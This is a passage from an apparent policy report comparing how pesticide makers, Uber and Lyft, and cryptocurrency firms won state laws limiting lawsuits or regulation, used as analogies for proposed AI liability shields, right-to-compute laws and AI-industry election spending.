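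Jackson's dissent shows that this is only partly true. A manufacturer can apply for a new label at any time, and at least six times the EPA let companies, including a Bayer subsidiary, add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval. The majority answered that EPA rules require approval for any statement about a product's hazards, and that in any case the agency had never required this warning.

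For glyphosate, Bayer has the stronger argument. The EPA had studied the cancer question many times and reached the same answer, so it would probably have rejected an application for a cancer warning. The argument is weaker for a chemical that the EPA last examined years ago, or for a danger that the manufacturer knows about and the agency doesn't. The state bills didn't distinguish between these cases, and most covered every registered pesticide, including paraquat and chlorpyrifos, which are the subject of separate lawsuits.

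Opponents of the bills also object that approval depends on the companies' own data. The manufacturer submits the test results and proposes the label, and the EPA reviews them. Approval can be wrong even when nobody hides anything. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup product's label, which did not mention leaks. The agency soon found that the container could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it fined Monsanto for selling a mislabeled pesticide.

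The majority answers that the EPA has other ways to learn about its mistakes. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the agency must review each registration every 15 years, and anyone can petition it to change or cancel a registration and go to court if it refuses. These are real safeguards, but most depend on the company's honesty or on someone outside it already having the evidence. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that nobody else knew existed. A 15-year review cycle can also leave a product that people use every spring without a needed warning for too long.

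### Federal agreements and federal approval in AI bills

The label laws resemble the part of Illinois's SB 3444 that let an AI developer qualify for the liability shield by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. In both cases, a company's dealings with the federal government replace a jury's judgment about whether the company did enough.

The label laws block only claims about warnings and apply whether a pesticide injures one person or thousands, while SB 3444 would have blocked negligence claims of every kind, but only after the largest disasters.

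A more important difference is that the EPA must find that a pesticide will not generally cause unreasonable harm before anyone can sell it. The EPA can refuse approval, demand more tests, order a new warning or take the product off the market. SB 3444 would have given the federal agency none of these powers.

Under the original 1947 pesticide statute, companies had to register their products with the secretary of agriculture, who could not refuse. In 1972 Congress created the present system, in which the regulator can refuse. The majority in *Durnell* traces the clause under which registration is no defense to the earlier period, when registration did not show that a product complied with the law. The Illinois proposal would have combined a federal role about as weak as the one in 1947 with a much stronger defense for companies.

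Giving an AI agency the EPA's powers would answer this objection but raise others. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas called pesticide registration a "formidable barrier to entry" for companies that can't pay for the scientific studies. A similar system for frontier models would favor the largest developers. AI models also change much faster than weedkillers, so an approval could be out of date within months.

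*Durnell* also shows how a federal AI law could end lawsuits without mentioning them. If Congress set up a system for approving models and barred states from adding "requirements", a developer could argue that a negligence verdict was one of those requirements. To set a single national safety standard and still let injured people sue, legislators would need to include a clear savings clause.

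## Ride-hailing companies and state insurance and liability laws

Uber and Lyft run apps that connect passengers with people driving their own cars. Unlike Bayer, which had federal approval for its product when it asked states for protection from lawsuits, they began service in many cities in violation of local or state rules. After gaining riders and drivers, they asked legislatures to legalize the service and stop cities from regulating it. Nearly all these laws covered insurance for crashes, and since 2023 Uber has gone back to legislatures to reduce what it pays crash victims.

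### Starting service before it was legal

When Uber and Lyft launched in Philadelphia, the city's parking authority ordered rides through the app, ticketed the drivers and impounded their cars. Uber promised to cover the drivers' costs and began blocking ride requests from people connected with the authority. Ten months later, Uber was still operating illegally, with more than 12,000 drivers in the city. Pennsylvania's utility regulator also sought an $11.3 million fine for over 120,000 violations, according to *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report for two groups that campaign for workers, the National Employment Law Project and the Partnership for Working Families. The regulator settled for $3.5 million, or less than $30 per violation.

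In Austin, Texas, the city council required fingerprint background checks for drivers. Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million on a ballot campaign for a looser ordinance. They lost, and two days later, in May 2016, they stopped service there. In 2017, after Uber had sent 26 lobbyists to the capitol, the state legislature overrode the rules in Austin, Houston and other cities.

By January 2018, 48 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on ride-hailing, all in less than five years, and 41 states had taken away some or all of their cities' power to regulate it. OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation*, a survey from the same year, counted 42 such states. These laws vary widely. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Gig Economy*, Hawaii stops its counties only from regulating drivers' insurance, while Florida forbids any local regulation of the companies or their drivers.

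Borkholder and colleagues call this deregulation and say the companies "bamboozled" customers into lobbying for them, often by claiming that a city was forcing the companies out when it only wanted to enforce safety rules. The political scientist Ruth Berins Collier, with Dubal and Carter, interprets similar events differently in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018). In their account, Uber first disregarded the taxi rules, which stayed in force for taxis, and then won separate, more favorable rules for itself. They describe riders and drivers as scattered, powerless groups whom Uber represented when their interests matched the company's. On this view, many riders who emailed a council member did want the service, but Uber decided which terms they were defending.

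What happened in Austin supports both accounts. Tens of thousands of people signed Uber's petition, so there was real demand for the service, but most voters chose to keep the stricter rules. Borkholder's group chose the six states it researched in depth partly because the companies had been active there, so aggressive tactics may have been less common elsewhere. Both studies found that Uber mostly won.

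### Why Uber preferred state legislatures

Tobacco companies had wanted states to override cities because there were too many cities to lobby. Uber had further reasons, according to Borkholder and colleagues. State and federal law determine whether a driver is an employee, so a city council could not have settled that question in Uber's favor. City officials also knew the taxi business well, and taxi companies, drivers and disability groups had more influence with them than with state legislators.

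The companies argued publicly that a patchwork of city rules was too costly. Borkholder and colleagues reply that a company whose software can change prices every three minutes can cope with different rules in different cities. That is a good answer for the company but not for its drivers, who cross city lines all day. Mobility Lab, a transportation research group, points out that before California changed its law, a driver might have needed a business license from every city. A state could have fixed that problem and still let cities require fingerprint checks.

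Congress played little part in Uber's campaign, so the company was not turning to the states as a second choice. The campaign better fits the idea that companies look for legislators who need help. Uber wrote or co-wrote the first drafts of bills in Oregon and Ohio, and in Ohio its lobbyist also sent the sponsors draft testimony to deliver. But Uber also got a statewide law in New York, where legislators have large staffs. It spent $1.8 million on lobbying there in the first half of 2017, more than any other group.

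### The 2015 agreement with insurers

The first ride-hailing drivers had a gap in their insurance because personal car insurance often excludes driving for pay, and few part-time drivers bought commercial policies. The gap was widest when a driver had the app on but no passenger, because the driver's insurer could argue that the driver was working while the company could argue that no ride had begun. In 2014 Colorado became the first state to pass a law addressing the gap, but for that waiting time the law initially required only "contingent" coverage, which pays after the driver's own insurer denies a claim, according to the insurance trade group NAMIC.

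In March 2015 Uber, Lyft, four large insurers and three insurance trade groups agreed on a model bill for all the states. CapitolBeatOK's *UBER distributes proposed ‘TNC’ insurance* lists the signers, who included State Farm and Allstate. The bill divides a driver's time into three periods, which Uber's *Introducing the TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill* explains:

- In Period 1 the driver is logged in and waiting for a request. Insurance must cover at least $50,000 per injured person, $100,000 for all injuries in a crash and $25,000 for property damage.
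- In Period 2 the driver is on the way to pick someone up, and in Period 3 the passenger is in the car. Insurance must cover at least $1 million.

The company, the driver or both can buy this coverage. In return, insurers can exclude ride-hailing from personal policies. The *TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill* (2015) requires companies to warn drivers that their own policy might not pay.

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits another car. The other motorist has $300,000 in losses, their passenger has $80,000, and their car has $20,000 in damage. The at-fault driver's personal policy pays up to $30,000 per person and $25,000 for property, but excludes ride-hailing.

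| When the crash happens | Motorist gets | Passenger gets | Car | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App off | $30,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $320,000 |
| Waiting for a request, no state law and no company coverage | $0 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Period 1 under the model bill | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $280,000 |
| Period 2 or 3 under the model bill | $300,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

The model bill helped both victims, but the injured motorist's payment depends on whether the driver had accepted a ride request a few seconds earlier. The $1 million requirement was generous by taxi-industry standards. The National Academies found that the median state requirement for taxis in 2013 was $300,000 in total coverage per crash, which would have left $100,000 unpaid in this case.

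Insurance laws for ride-hailing spread quickly, and Mobility Lab reported that every state except Oregon had passed one. But Borkholder and colleagues found that in many states the companies seem to have used the insurance agreement to add other provisions, such as limits on cities and a clause on drivers' employment status. Legislators who wanted to close the insurance gap had to accept those provisions too.

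The required insurance amounts have not kept up with inflation. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a group of state lawmakers, adopted its own *Model Act to Regulate Insurance Requirements for Transportation Network Companies* in July 2015 and has renewed it several times (NCOIL, 2015). The version NCOIL (2026) published eleven years later still requires only $50,000 in coverage per person while a driver waits for a request.

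### Why it matters whether drivers are employees

The required insurance does not fully cover the worst crashes. If a driver carrying a passenger paralyzes a pedestrian whose losses come to $3 million, the policy pays $1 million. The pedestrian can sue the driver for the other $2 million, but few drivers have that much money.

Whether the company owes the rest depends largely on whether the driver is an employee or an independent contractor. Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule usually doesn't apply to independent contractors. If the driver is an employee, Uber owes the pedestrian $2 million. If the driver is a contractor, the pedestrian will probably have to prove that Uber itself was careless, for example by ignoring the driver's record of dangerous driving.

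Courts decide a worker's status mainly by how much control the company has over the work. Collier, Dubal and Carter's *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (2017) concludes that Uber has a great deal of control. It sets fares, uses bonuses and price changes to influence when and where people drive, and can suspend drivers through its rating system. Uber responds that it only supplies software that matches riders with drivers, who choose their own hours.

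Borkholder and colleagues found that 25 states had statutes presuming or declaring that ride-hailing drivers were not employees. Florida's law says that a company is not considered to "own, control, operate, direct, or manage" the drivers or their cars. A crash victim in Florida would therefore find it hard to argue that Uber had the control that vicarious liability usually requires. A law that only exempted drivers from unemployment insurance would make that argument easier.

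Uber probably wanted these provisions more to avoid the costs of employing drivers than to avoid crash lawsuits. Treating drivers as employees would have meant paying minimum wages, overtime and payroll taxes, and experts cited by Borkholder and colleagues estimated that it would raise the companies' operating costs by 30%. In 2015, Alaska's labor department told Uber that it had to pay for workers' compensation, and in 2017 the legislature passed a law that said drivers weren't employees. Protection from vicarious liability was a side effect that legislators may not have noticed. Borkholder and colleagues found no public hearing on the 2017 bills in Florida or Texas at which anyone raised the drivers' status.

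### The 2023 Texas law

Uber later asked Texas for direct protection. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1745* (2023), a ride-hailing company that has met its legal duties regarding a driver, such as background checks, is not vicariously liable for that driver unless the victim proves that the company was grossly negligent. In Texas, gross negligence means ignoring a known extreme risk, which is close to recklessness. The victim must prove gross negligence by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than in most civil cases.

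Uber and Texans for Lawsuit Reform, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, testified for the bill, and the state's trial lawyers testified against it. The committee approved it 8–0, according to a Texas Legislature summary. Supporters were concerned that the law requiring $1 million of insurance had attracted frivolous lawsuits, according to another Texas Legislature analysis. That may be true of minor crashes, where a lawyer might exaggerate an injury because a large policy is available. But it is a poor reason to limit claims above $1 million, because the required insurance doesn't cover them.

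The paralyzed pedestrian in Texas can still collect the $1 million from the insurer and sue Uber for its own negligence. The law preserves claims that a company let someone drive when it knew they were disqualified. Texas mainly protects Uber from claims over someone else's negligence. Illinois's SB 3444 went further and protected AI developers from claims over their own.

### Uber's campaigns against lawyers' fees

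A company can also reduce what it pays without changing who is liable, by making lawsuits less profitable for lawyers. Most injured people pay their lawyers a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever they win. Uber backed a Nevada ballot initiative to cap these fees at 20% in civil cases, but the state's supreme court blocked it in early 2025 because the initiative's description would have misled voters.

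Uber tried again in California that fall with a proposed constitutional amendment. It would have limited the fees of car crash victims' lawyers by letting victims keep at least 75% of what they won. Victims would also have needed stronger proof to recover some medical costs. The fee limit would not have applied to defendants' lawyers, according to the California Secretary of State's official summary.

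Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, has published an account of a California family whose lawyer won them $3.4 million after four years. The lawyer received $1.2 million, or about 35%. Uber's cap would have limited the lawyer's fee to $850,000 and left the family with $350,000 more.

That family would have been better off if the lawyer had still taken the case. *Uber's fight to lock poor plaintiffs out of the courthouse* (2025), an op-ed in The Sacramento Bee, argued that lawyers would turn away people who can't pay in advance. If a claim is worth $60,000 and takes $18,000 of a lawyer's time, a 35% fee brings in $21,000, but a 25% fee brings in only $15,000, so the lawyer would lose money and probably decline. The cap would help people with large, strong claims and hurt people with small or uncertain ones. It would also save Uber money, since a victim without a lawyer is less likely to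 sue.

California's trial lawyers responded with their own initiative, which would have increased Uber's liability for sexual misconduct. Both initiatives qualified for the November 2026 ballot, and each side raised or set aside more than $75 million, according to CalMatters (2026). In June the two sides made a deal and withdrew both measures. Governor Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 623, on June 25, the last day to withdraw an initiative from the ballot.

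SB 623 covers only ride-hailing crashes from 2027 on. It limits what victims can recover for treatment from doctors who agree to wait for payment until the lawsuit ends. The limit is the 70th percentile of what providers in the area charge, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *S.B. No. 623* (2026) analysis. If a surgeon bills $100,000 for an operation and that percentile is $60,000, the victim can recover no more than $60,000, and the surgeon can't collect the other $40,000 from the victim. Some doctors may therefore become less willing to treat crash victims who can't pay up front. The law does not cap lawyers' fees, but it bans lawyers from taking kickbacks for sending clients to these doctors. It also requires Uber to check its drivers' criminal records every year.

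The bargain reached legislators as a finished package just before a deadline, as California's napkin deal had in 1987. The Senate committee held its hearing two days before the deadline and knew of no opposition, but it warned that opponents might not have had time to appear.

### Less insurance for passengers in California

Uber and Lyft had made another deal in California a year earlier. In October 2025, Newsom signed a law that lets drivers unionize while remaining contractors and, in exchange, a second law that cut the companies' insurance requirements, according to LexisNexis' *CA’s New Rideshare Driver Unionization Law* (2025). The second law lowered the required uninsured and underinsured motorist coverage from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per crash, Particle.news' *Newsom Signs Law Letting Uber and Lyft Drivers Unionize, Cuts Insurance Mandate* reports. This coverage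 pays when the other driver was at fault and has too little insurance.

If an uninsured driver hit an Uber and a passenger had $400,000 in losses, California's old insurance requirement would have covered the full amount. The new minimum would cover $60,000. The deal gave drivers bargaining rights but reduced insurance for both drivers and passengers. A consumer group has since accused Uber of misleading legislators about the insurance bill, and one legislator has questioned Uber's dealings with the committee that handled it, according to CalMatters' *Uber passed an insurance law in California* (2026).

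### What the public gained and lost

The early state laws gave people legal ride-hailing service in nearly every state and closed an insurance gap that would have left some crash victims with no money from any insurer. But closing that gap did not require banning city rules. In Texas, the state law ended fingerprint checks in Austin, Galveston and Houston. It also ended rules in Austin and Houston that barred drivers from working more than 12 hours a day and might have prevented some crashes.

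The later laws are harder to defend as a bargain for the public. The first laws required companies or drivers to buy insurance in return for legal status. Uber already had legal status by 2023, so when Texas limited vicarious liability, it got little in return beyond the promise of fewer lawsuits and lower costs. California got more in 2026 because the trial lawyers had a ballot measure that threatened Uber.

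This sequence is relevant to safe harbors for AI companies because a legislature has the most bargaining power before it grants protection, and the conditions it sets can weaken later. The $50,000 limit lost value through inflation, and California cut its $1 million requirement for uninsured drivers. If a state required AI developers to carry insurance in exchange for a liability shield, it could protect victims better by tying the required amount to inflation and ending the shield if the requirement was reduced.

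### Would AI users protest a ban?

Uber could threaten to leave a city because many riders would miss it the next day and drivers would lose income. AI companies can also reach many users through an app, and businesses that build products on their models would lose income much as Uber's drivers would. If a state tried to ban general-purpose chatbots, the companies could probably organize a large protest.

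But the state bills on AI liability are not bans. People could still use chatbots under a rule that lets injured people sue for negligence, so users have little reason to campaign against it. That would change only if a company threatened to leave the state. In 2024, OpenAI's Kwon warned that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but OpenAI did not threaten to leave. A threat to withdraw a chatbot from California would also be less believable than Uber's threat in Austin, because California is a far larger market and users could switch to a competitor unless the main developers all left together, as Uber and Lyft did.

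Users also mattered less to Uber's political success than many people think. The company lost the vote in Austin, then used lobbyists to win in the state legislature. When it sought to limit lawsuits in California, its ads attacked unscrupulous lawyers, who are easier to criticize than crash victims. AI companies that want protection from lawsuits could do the same without mobilizing users.

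## Cryptocurrency companies and the first state laws

Cryptocurrency companies went to Wyoming mainly for legal status rather than protection from lawsuits. A cryptocurrency is a digital token recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. In the 2010s it was often unclear whether a token was a security, a currency or a piece of property, and whether a company needed a bank license to hold tokens for customers. Starting in 2018, Wyoming settled many of these questions in the industry's favor. A company can choose which state charters it, but not which state's tort law covers the people it injures. Wyoming is therefore a good test of whether companies go to the states for regulatory arbitrage.

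### What Wyoming offered

The first law, Wyoming's *Open blockchain tokens-exemptions* (2018), exempted people who develop, sell or help exchange certain tokens from some state securities and money transmission laws. The *Wyoming Utility Token Act* (2019) then classified these tokens as personal property, on the theory that a token needs no exemption if its holder can only use it up. A token that buys ten hours of computer time would qualify, but one that pays a share of the developer's profits would not. Neither law could exempt anyone from federal securities law.

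Wyoming also created a new kind of bank in 2019, the special purpose depository institution. It takes deposits from businesses and doesn't make loans, which suited cryptocurrency companies that had trouble getting ordinary bank accounts.

In 2021 Wyoming let decentralized autonomous organizations, groups that run themselves largely through software on a blockchain, register as limited liability companies. Without a formal legal structure, such a group is a partnership by default, and each member can be liable for all of its debts. If hackers stole $5 million because the group was careless, the victims could try to collect the full amount from one wealthy member. If the group is registered, victims can usually collect only from the group itself, unless a member was personally at fault.

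This is the Wyoming law that most affects who pays for harm, and it works differently from a liability shield like SB 3444. Courts generally look to the state where a company was formed to decide whether its owners must pay its debts, so the members are generally protected in other states too. The organization itself can still be sued wherever it hurts someone.

### Who wrote the laws

Amazon gave a Virginia legislator a finished privacy bill, while in Wyoming people from the cryptocurrency industry helped decide which bills the legislature's own lawyers should write. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Blockchain Task Force Summary of Proceedings* (2019) lists seven legislators and three other members at a meeting in May 2019, including Caitlin Long, a non-legislator who later founded Custodia Bank. Jesse Powell of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken spoke at the meeting and suggested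 letting people rent a limited liability company for as little as a day.

Long argued that programmers should have criminal and civil immunity and shouldn't be liable when other people misuse their code. The task force ordered a bill that would give programmers "appropriate criminal immunity," and later asked staff to add immunity and limited liability for people who operate a blockchain's computers or vote on its rules. But immunity was one of 11 subjects on which the task force ordered legislation. Most of the others concerned what companies could do, such as issue new kinds of tokens or transmit money without a state license.

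The task force was also wary of Congress. Long warned that a pending federal bill, the Token Taxonomy Act, would preempt much of what Wyoming had done, and the members voted to ask the state's congressional delegation to protect its laws. At least some of the industry's representatives preferred a favorable state law to a federal one they considered badly drafted, which suggests that deadlock in Congress was not the industry's only reason for going to Wyoming.

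Companies had to move to Wyoming to get some of the benefits. The state's program for testing financial products outside the usual rules was open only to businesses with their principal operations there, according to the Florida Bar Business Law Section's *Wyoming Blockchain Legislation*. According to Stanford RegTrax, a database of financial technology rules, Kraken applied for the first of the new bank charters, and Long's company Custodia, then called Avanti, received one too. Only a handful of companies have received one. Custodia calls the state "America's leading crypto hub" in its court filings, but a company can register in Wyoming and keep nearly all its staff elsewhere.

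### Custodia's charter and the Federal Reserve

A bank needs a master account, its own account at the Federal Reserve, to send money directly to other banks. Custodia applied for one in 2020. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City told the company that it was legally eligible and there were "no showstoppers," according to Custodia Bank's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for Supreme Court review. Internal memos described the bank's capital as adequate and its risk management as strong. In 2023 the Kansas City Fed rejected the application because it was concerned about banks whose business was concentrated in cryptocurrency.

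Custodia sued, arguing that a 1980 statute required the Kansas City Fed to open an account for it. The statute says that the Fed's services "shall be available" to eligible banks that aren't members of the Federal Reserve System. The Fed relied on an older provision, under which a reserve bank "may" accept a bank's deposits. A federal judge in Wyoming ruled against Custodia in 2024, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit did the same by a vote of two to one in *Custodia Bank v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2025). The majority read the 1980 statute as a pricing rule that requires the Fed to charge every bank the same fees but not to open an account for each one.

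Judge Timothy Tymkovich dissented, arguing that the decision gives the Fed a veto over the states' power to charter banks. He thought the Fed could control a risky bank in other ways, such as limiting its deposits or the size of its transfers. In March 2026 the full court voted 7–3 against rehearing the case, and on November 16 the Supreme Court declined to take it, as the ABA Banking Journal reported in *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026). The journal's publisher, the American Bankers Association, had supported the Fed in court. Its members already had Fed accounts and would have faced a new competitor.

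Custodia used arbitrage to get a charter, but it did not get the federal service that would have made the charter valuable. Long had warned the task force in 2019 that a proposed Fed rule might restrict Wyoming's new banks.

The charter still had some value. Days before the 7–3 vote, the Kansas City Fed gave Kraken the first limited master account for a cryptocurrency company, according to The Block's *Custodia's five-year fight for a Fed master account effectively ends* (2026). Kraken's bank has the same kind of Wyoming charter as Custodia. The charter let both companies apply, but federal officials decided which got an account and when. An AI company that won favorable treatment from one state would have the same problem if its business depended on a federal license.

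### From state law to uniform and federal law

Wyoming's laws were also meant to influence other states. In 2019 the task force asked the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, to include Wyoming in any revision of the Uniform Commercial Code. Every state has adopted the code in some form, and it covers commercial matters such as sales and secured loans.

The commission and the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors, approved amendments on digital assets in 2022. More than half the states have adopted them. The amendments set rules for who owns a token when two people claim it. If a thief sells a stolen token to someone who pays a fair price, takes control of it and has no reason to suspect a theft, the buyer can keep it and the original owner has to pursue the thief. Wyoming showed that states were willing to legislate on the subject,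 but the national drafters created their own category, the "controllable electronic record," rather than copying Wyoming's categories of digital asset.

The GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law that President Trump signed in July 2025, gives state regulation a more definite place, within limits set by Congress. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A company with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding can choose state regulation if federal officials find the state's rules "substantially similar" to the federal ones. A company that grows past that limit generally has to move to federal oversight or get a waiver.

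Congress found it harder to agree on market structure, meaning which federal agency regulates which tokens and exchanges. The House passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025 by 294–134. In January 2026 the Senate Banking Committee postponed its vote on a version of the bill after Coinbase, the largest American exchange, withdrew its support. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own version later that month without any Democratic votes. Coinbase had asked for federal rules for years but was willing to delay them over their content, much as technology companies had opposed federal privacy bills that allowed private lawsuits.

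### Laws to protect cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners, another part of the industry, had a problem with their neighbors over noise. They run warehouses full of computers that maintain the blockchain and earn new coins, and the cooling fans can be heard day and night. The Satoshi Action Fund, a bitcoin advocacy group, wrote a model bill that would stop local governments from using zoning and noise rules against the mines. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the bill, says in its *State Legislation Alert* that the fund first called it "Right to Mine" and later "Blockchain Basics."

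Arkansas and Montana passed versions of a "right to mine" law in 2023. Arkansas barred local governments from setting noise limits for home mining stricter than their general limits, according to Blockworks' *Time is running out for Arkansas locals*. Montana's *Senate Bill No. 178* (2023) also prohibited electricity rates that discriminated against miners. By May 2024, the Louisiana House had unanimously passed a similar bill, according to Marketplace's *Right to mine crypto laws are making their way across the US* (2024).

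Arkansas legislators soon reconsidered the 2023 law, because the mines that arrived after it passed drew complaints. In 2024 they made an exception to the session's budget-only rule to deal with the problem. Senator Joshua Bryant, who had sponsored the law, told Little Rock Public Radio (2024) that he wanted to create a state framework, not repeal the law.

The new laws let local governments regulate mines again and required the mines to reduce their noise. They also gave neighbors within 2,000 feet standing to sue, according to the Arkansas Senate's *State and Local Regulations of Data Centers*. A campaign to limit regulation had ended with an additional right to sue. The reversal took only a year because residents could hear the noise and knew where it came from. People harmed by a badly tested AI model may not know that the model was involved, so a mistake in an AI law could take longer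 to correct.

### Montana's right to compute

Daniel Zolnikov, the senator who sponsored Montana's mining law, also sponsored the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). It covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it protects AI companies as well as miners. If a government action restricts the private use of computing for lawful purposes and infringes on rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* compares this to strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test that courts apply.

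Suppose a Montana city requires a permit to train any model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The act counts permits and tests as government actions, so the city would need to identify a public interest of the highest order and show that no less restrictive rule would protect it. A developer could argue that the city should try incident reports first. The city would also struggle to show that the permit was "demonstrably" necessary before any model had caused a disaster. The standard is therefore hardest to meet for rules meant to prevent a kind of accident that has never happened.

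The act lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centers. It also restricts the state legislature less than it restricts a city, because a later legislature can pass a law that contradicts an ordinary statute. New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional amendment, which would have bound future legislatures, but the state House rejected it.

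Montana's act doesn't address civil liability. Someone injured by a model because its developer was careless can still sue for negligence. The act covers measures "enacted by a government entity" that restrict lawful use, and an order to pay for an injury doesn't fit that description well, even if a developer argued, as Monsanto did successfully in *Durnell*, that a duty under tort law is itself a kind of government rule. The developer would have a better argument against a new statute that made AI companies strictly liable, because that would at least be an enacted law.

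The act does impose one safety duty. Whoever uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy, but only after putting the system into operation. The act sets no penalty for failing to write one. Legislators added the policy requirement to the bill's title in place of a reference to "shutdown capabilities." If the chlorine accident happened in Montana and the waterworks counted as critical infrastructure, the water company, not the developer, would have needed a policy.

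### How the law became a model bill

Montana's governor signed the act in April 2025. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) adopted a model version that August, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding computational liberty in America*. An article republished by the free-market R Street Institute, *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, calls the two texts "essentially identical." The one important difference is that ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* omits the duty to write a risk management policy. It still lists requiring infrastructure operators to write one as a compelling interest, so a state could add the duty later.

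This is policy diffusion in which the state law came before the model bill. LSSC, a group that defends cities' powers, reports in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) that by late April 2026 there were five right-to-compute proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most of them based on ALEC's text. New Hampshire's House passed its bill in March, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026).

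Free-market think tanks have been the most visible supporters of these bills. Barkley and Chinault work for one such supporter, the Abundance Institute. In *Right to compute explained*, they credit Montana's Frontier Institute with getting the first bill passed, and they give California's SB 1047 as an example of what such laws should prevent. They object that SB 1047 regulated models for their computing power rather than for any harm they had done. They also say that a right to compute would not excuse anyone from existing law. The bills are therefore good evidence of a campaign against AI regulation, but not of a campaign by AI companies to escape lawsuits.

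### Election money, from Fairshake to the AI funds

The cryptocurrency industry also spent heavily on elections, and AI investors have copied its method. Fairshake is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate with candidates. Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz provided most of its money. Fairshake and two affiliated funds spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections.

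About $40 million of that went to defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost by less than four percentage points. Fairshake's money may have mattered, but Trump won Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might have lost anyway. Nearly all the candidates Fairshake supported won, but many were already favorites, so this is also weak evidence of its influence.

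It may have had a larger effect on people who weren't running. In June 2025, 18 Senate Democrats voted for the stablecoin law. Some had probably noticed what happened to Brown, though others had supported such a law for years.

| Fund | Main known backers | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz | $193 million available in January 2026 |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | $125 million raised in 2025 |
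| Meta's political funds | Meta | $65 million planned for 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with some of Fairshake's donors and one of its strategists. It wants a single national policy on AI instead of separate state laws, and it named New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first priorities. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, who was running for Congress. Its ads attacked his earlier work for Palantir, a contractor for immigration enforcement. Fairshake's ads had similarly often avoided mentioning cryptocurrency. Both funds seem to have doubted that voters would choose a candidate based on AI or cryptocurrency policy.

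Unlike Fairshake, the AI fund had a well-financed opponent from the same industry. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, started Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. The split between OpenAI's president and Anthropic resembles the one between the two companies over SB 3444. A legislator who supports a safety bill can therefore hope for help from one part of the industry if another part attacks.

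Meta's funds are the most focused on state legislatures, and they began by spending on races in Texas and Illinois. Few people vote in state legislative primaries and the candidates have little money, so $500,000, a small sum in a US Senate race, can pay for much of a district's advertising. Meta can also reach the legislators who write tort law without asking them for a particular bill.

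## What studies of copied bills and lobbying have measured

Amazon's draft in Virginia and California's napkin deal are well documented partly because they are striking, so they may not be typical of how states make laws. Larger studies, which compare the wording of hundreds of bills or in one case nearly a million, have found that state legislators often copy text from business groups, especially conservative legislators with little staff help. But only a small share of the copied bills limit lawsuits, and studies of AI bills have so far found little copying between states.

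### How researchers detect copying

Many of these studies use cosine similarity, a method for detecting plagiarism. A computer counts how often each word appears in each of two bills, multiplies the two counts for each word, and adds up the products. It then divides the total by the length of each bill's list of counts, which is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. Suppose one bill reads "Developers must publish safety plans" and another reads "Developers must publish safety reports." Each bill has five words, four of them shared, so the score is 4 ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8, or 80 on a 100-point scale.

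*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) used this method on safe haven laws, which let a parent give up an infant without being prosecuted. Indiana's 2000 law scored 71.2 against Texas's 1999 law, which is high for two real statutes. Indiana had copied whole passages but lowered the age limit and added protection for the identity of the person leaving the child.

Cosine similarity ignores word order, which can be a serious problem for laws about who may sue. "The attorney general may sue, but an injured person may not" gets a perfect score of 100 against "An injured person may sue, but the attorney general may not." Other researchers avoid this by searching for identical strings of words. Those two sentences share no five-word string. But this method misses a bill that borrows an idea and rewords it.

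Both methods can also mislead in other ways:

- Bills on the same subject share legal vocabulary even if nobody copied anything. Hansen and colleagues compared each law only with its closest match among earlier ones, to avoid counting this as copying.
- A small change can matter a great deal. Adding "this act creates no private right of action" to a 5,000-word bill would barely change its score.
- Researchers can only search for model bills they have. If a lobbyist privately emails a draft to one legislator, as in Virginia, the comparison will miss it unless the draft becomes public.

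Copied mistakes are better evidence of where a text came from than shared wording alone. Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC).

### Ten thousand copied bills

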